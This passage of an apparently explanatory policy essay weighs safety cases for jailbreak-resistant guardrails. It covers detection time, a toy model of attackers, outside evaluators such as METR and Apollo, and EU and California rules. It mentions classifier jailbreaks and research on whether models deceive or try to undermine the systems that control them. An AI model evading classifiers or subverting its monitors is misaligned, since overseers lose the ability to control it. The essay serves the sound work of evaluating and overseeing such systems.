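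Surviving attacks for several days is therefore a weak defence without fast detection, and Anthropic's argument relies on both. In its launch post, Anthropic said it wanted to make universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. In the system card, it promised to "move quickly" on repairs but gave no comparable timeframe.

Anthropic's 30-day record of traffic helps investigators find attacks spread over many requests. But if a bypass stays secret for 60 days, Anthropic will usually have deleted the first half of the evidence by the time it starts looking. And the records shorten $U$ only if a person or program searches them promptly.

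Anthropic's argument used a different standard from the one in Clymer's example. When the government suspended access in June, Anthropic said that its layers of defence made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already in use. This comparison avoids quantifying the harm, but it gives little reassurance if existing models are already too dangerous. Even if each developer's model were only as risky as the last, the total risk could grow, because each launch gives attackers another model to try.

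Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 did, because Opus 4.8 took over in the capability tests. But those tests didn't include attempts to evade the classifiers, so they support the conclusion only for people who ask openly. Whether it also holds for attackers depends on the red-team results.

Clymer's example deliberately covers only novices, but Anthropic said it was also worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous biology. Such a group can hire experts and keep a bypass secret, so a developer would need a separate safety case for it, probably with a much lower $S$ and a higher $U$.

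### Who checks the argument

Government testers can check some of these claims before launch. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government vetting of the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic made two voluntary commitments about guardrails. It promised to give US government partners early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, along with that model's safeguards. It also promised to share new safeguards built in response to serious jailbreaks, so that the government could test them independently.

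Testers often get little time. The UK institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. If an expert team needs three days on average to find a bypass, and is equally likely to find one on any day, it has about a 10% chance of finding nothing in a week. If it needs 30 days on average, the chance is 79%. A week of testing can therefore cast doubt on a claim that a guardrail survives for several days, but it can't confirm that one survives for a month.

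In autumn 2026, outside evaluators also began working inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

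METR's access could help it check a safety case for a guardrail, because insiders can see how long repairs take and what the monitoring misses. But its earlier reviews focused on other risks. One examined Anthropic's argument about the danger of models automating AI research (METR, 2026), which requires different evidence from testing whether a criminal can get past a classifier.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture covers guardrails more clearly, because it includes red-teaming and tests of safeguards (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it may have a commercial interest in models being released. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should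 be allowed to see.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their subject as alignment (whether models pursue the goals they are meant to), safeguards and monitoring. The two projects with published details mainly concern alignment:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to undermine the systems that control them.
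- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

A buyer would not learn from either project how long OpenAI's biology classifiers can withstand an expert attack. Apollo might learn something relevant about monitoring, since it will check whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt at subversion. But a monitor that can detect this kind of misbehavior may still miss a malicious user.

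The assessors can publish their findings independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo can also explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work. A finding of no problems means little unless readers know what the evaluators were allowed to examine.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but agreed that the access fell short of the promise.

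Anthropic's arrangement also has critics. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed these ties and the fact that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges's argument is a strong objection to relying on METR to stop a launch, but METR could still make a weak safety case harder to defend by publishing the case's flaws.

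### What the rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls for something close to a safety case. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models commit to safeguards that can withstand adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks. They also give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and what could invalidate that explanation. For a guardrail, one such condition might be a public universal jailbreak that the developer can't block within a week. The code also calls for independent external evaluation, with some exceptions.

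California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, focuses on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use outside parties to check whether their safeguards work. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

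The California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Many cyberattacks that a guardrail is meant to prevent would fall below that threshold. Neither the law nor the EU code specifies how many hours of red-teaming a guardrail needs or how long it must withstand it. The developer still chooses the limit in its safety case, but has to explain more of its reasoning than it otherwise might.

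### Are the numbers just guesses?

Nobody knows how many people would try to misuse a model, how long they would persist or how much damage they would do. If the simple model assumes 20 capable attackers and there are 200, it underestimates the risk by a factor of ten. A developer that wants to launch can also choose favourable numbers and present the result as a calculation. Clymer and colleagues call their own model a toy with highly uncertain inputs and warn against relying on a safety case very sensitive to its details.

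They reply that an uncertain model is usually more helpful than none. A developer that launches without one is still making assumptions about attackers, but others can't check those assumptions unless the developer writes them down.

The starting numbers in the simple model, for example, imply that attackers will find about 15 bypasses a month:

$$20 \times \frac{30}{30+10} = 15$$

If the developer detects 40 in the first month, it has underestimated the attackers or overestimated the guardrail. If it detects only two, there may be fewer attackers than expected, or the monitoring may be missing most of what they do. The developer can find out which by having trusted testers use a known bypass on the live service without warning the monitoring team. If the team takes three weeks to notice, the assumed detection time of ten days was too short.

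A developer can choose between two guardrails for the same model without knowing the number of attackers, $N$, because $N$ affects both equally. But to decide whether to launch at all, it needs some estimate of $N$ and of the damage each attacker could do. Red-teaming provides almost no evidence about either, so the developer needs help from people who study criminals, terrorists and hostile states.
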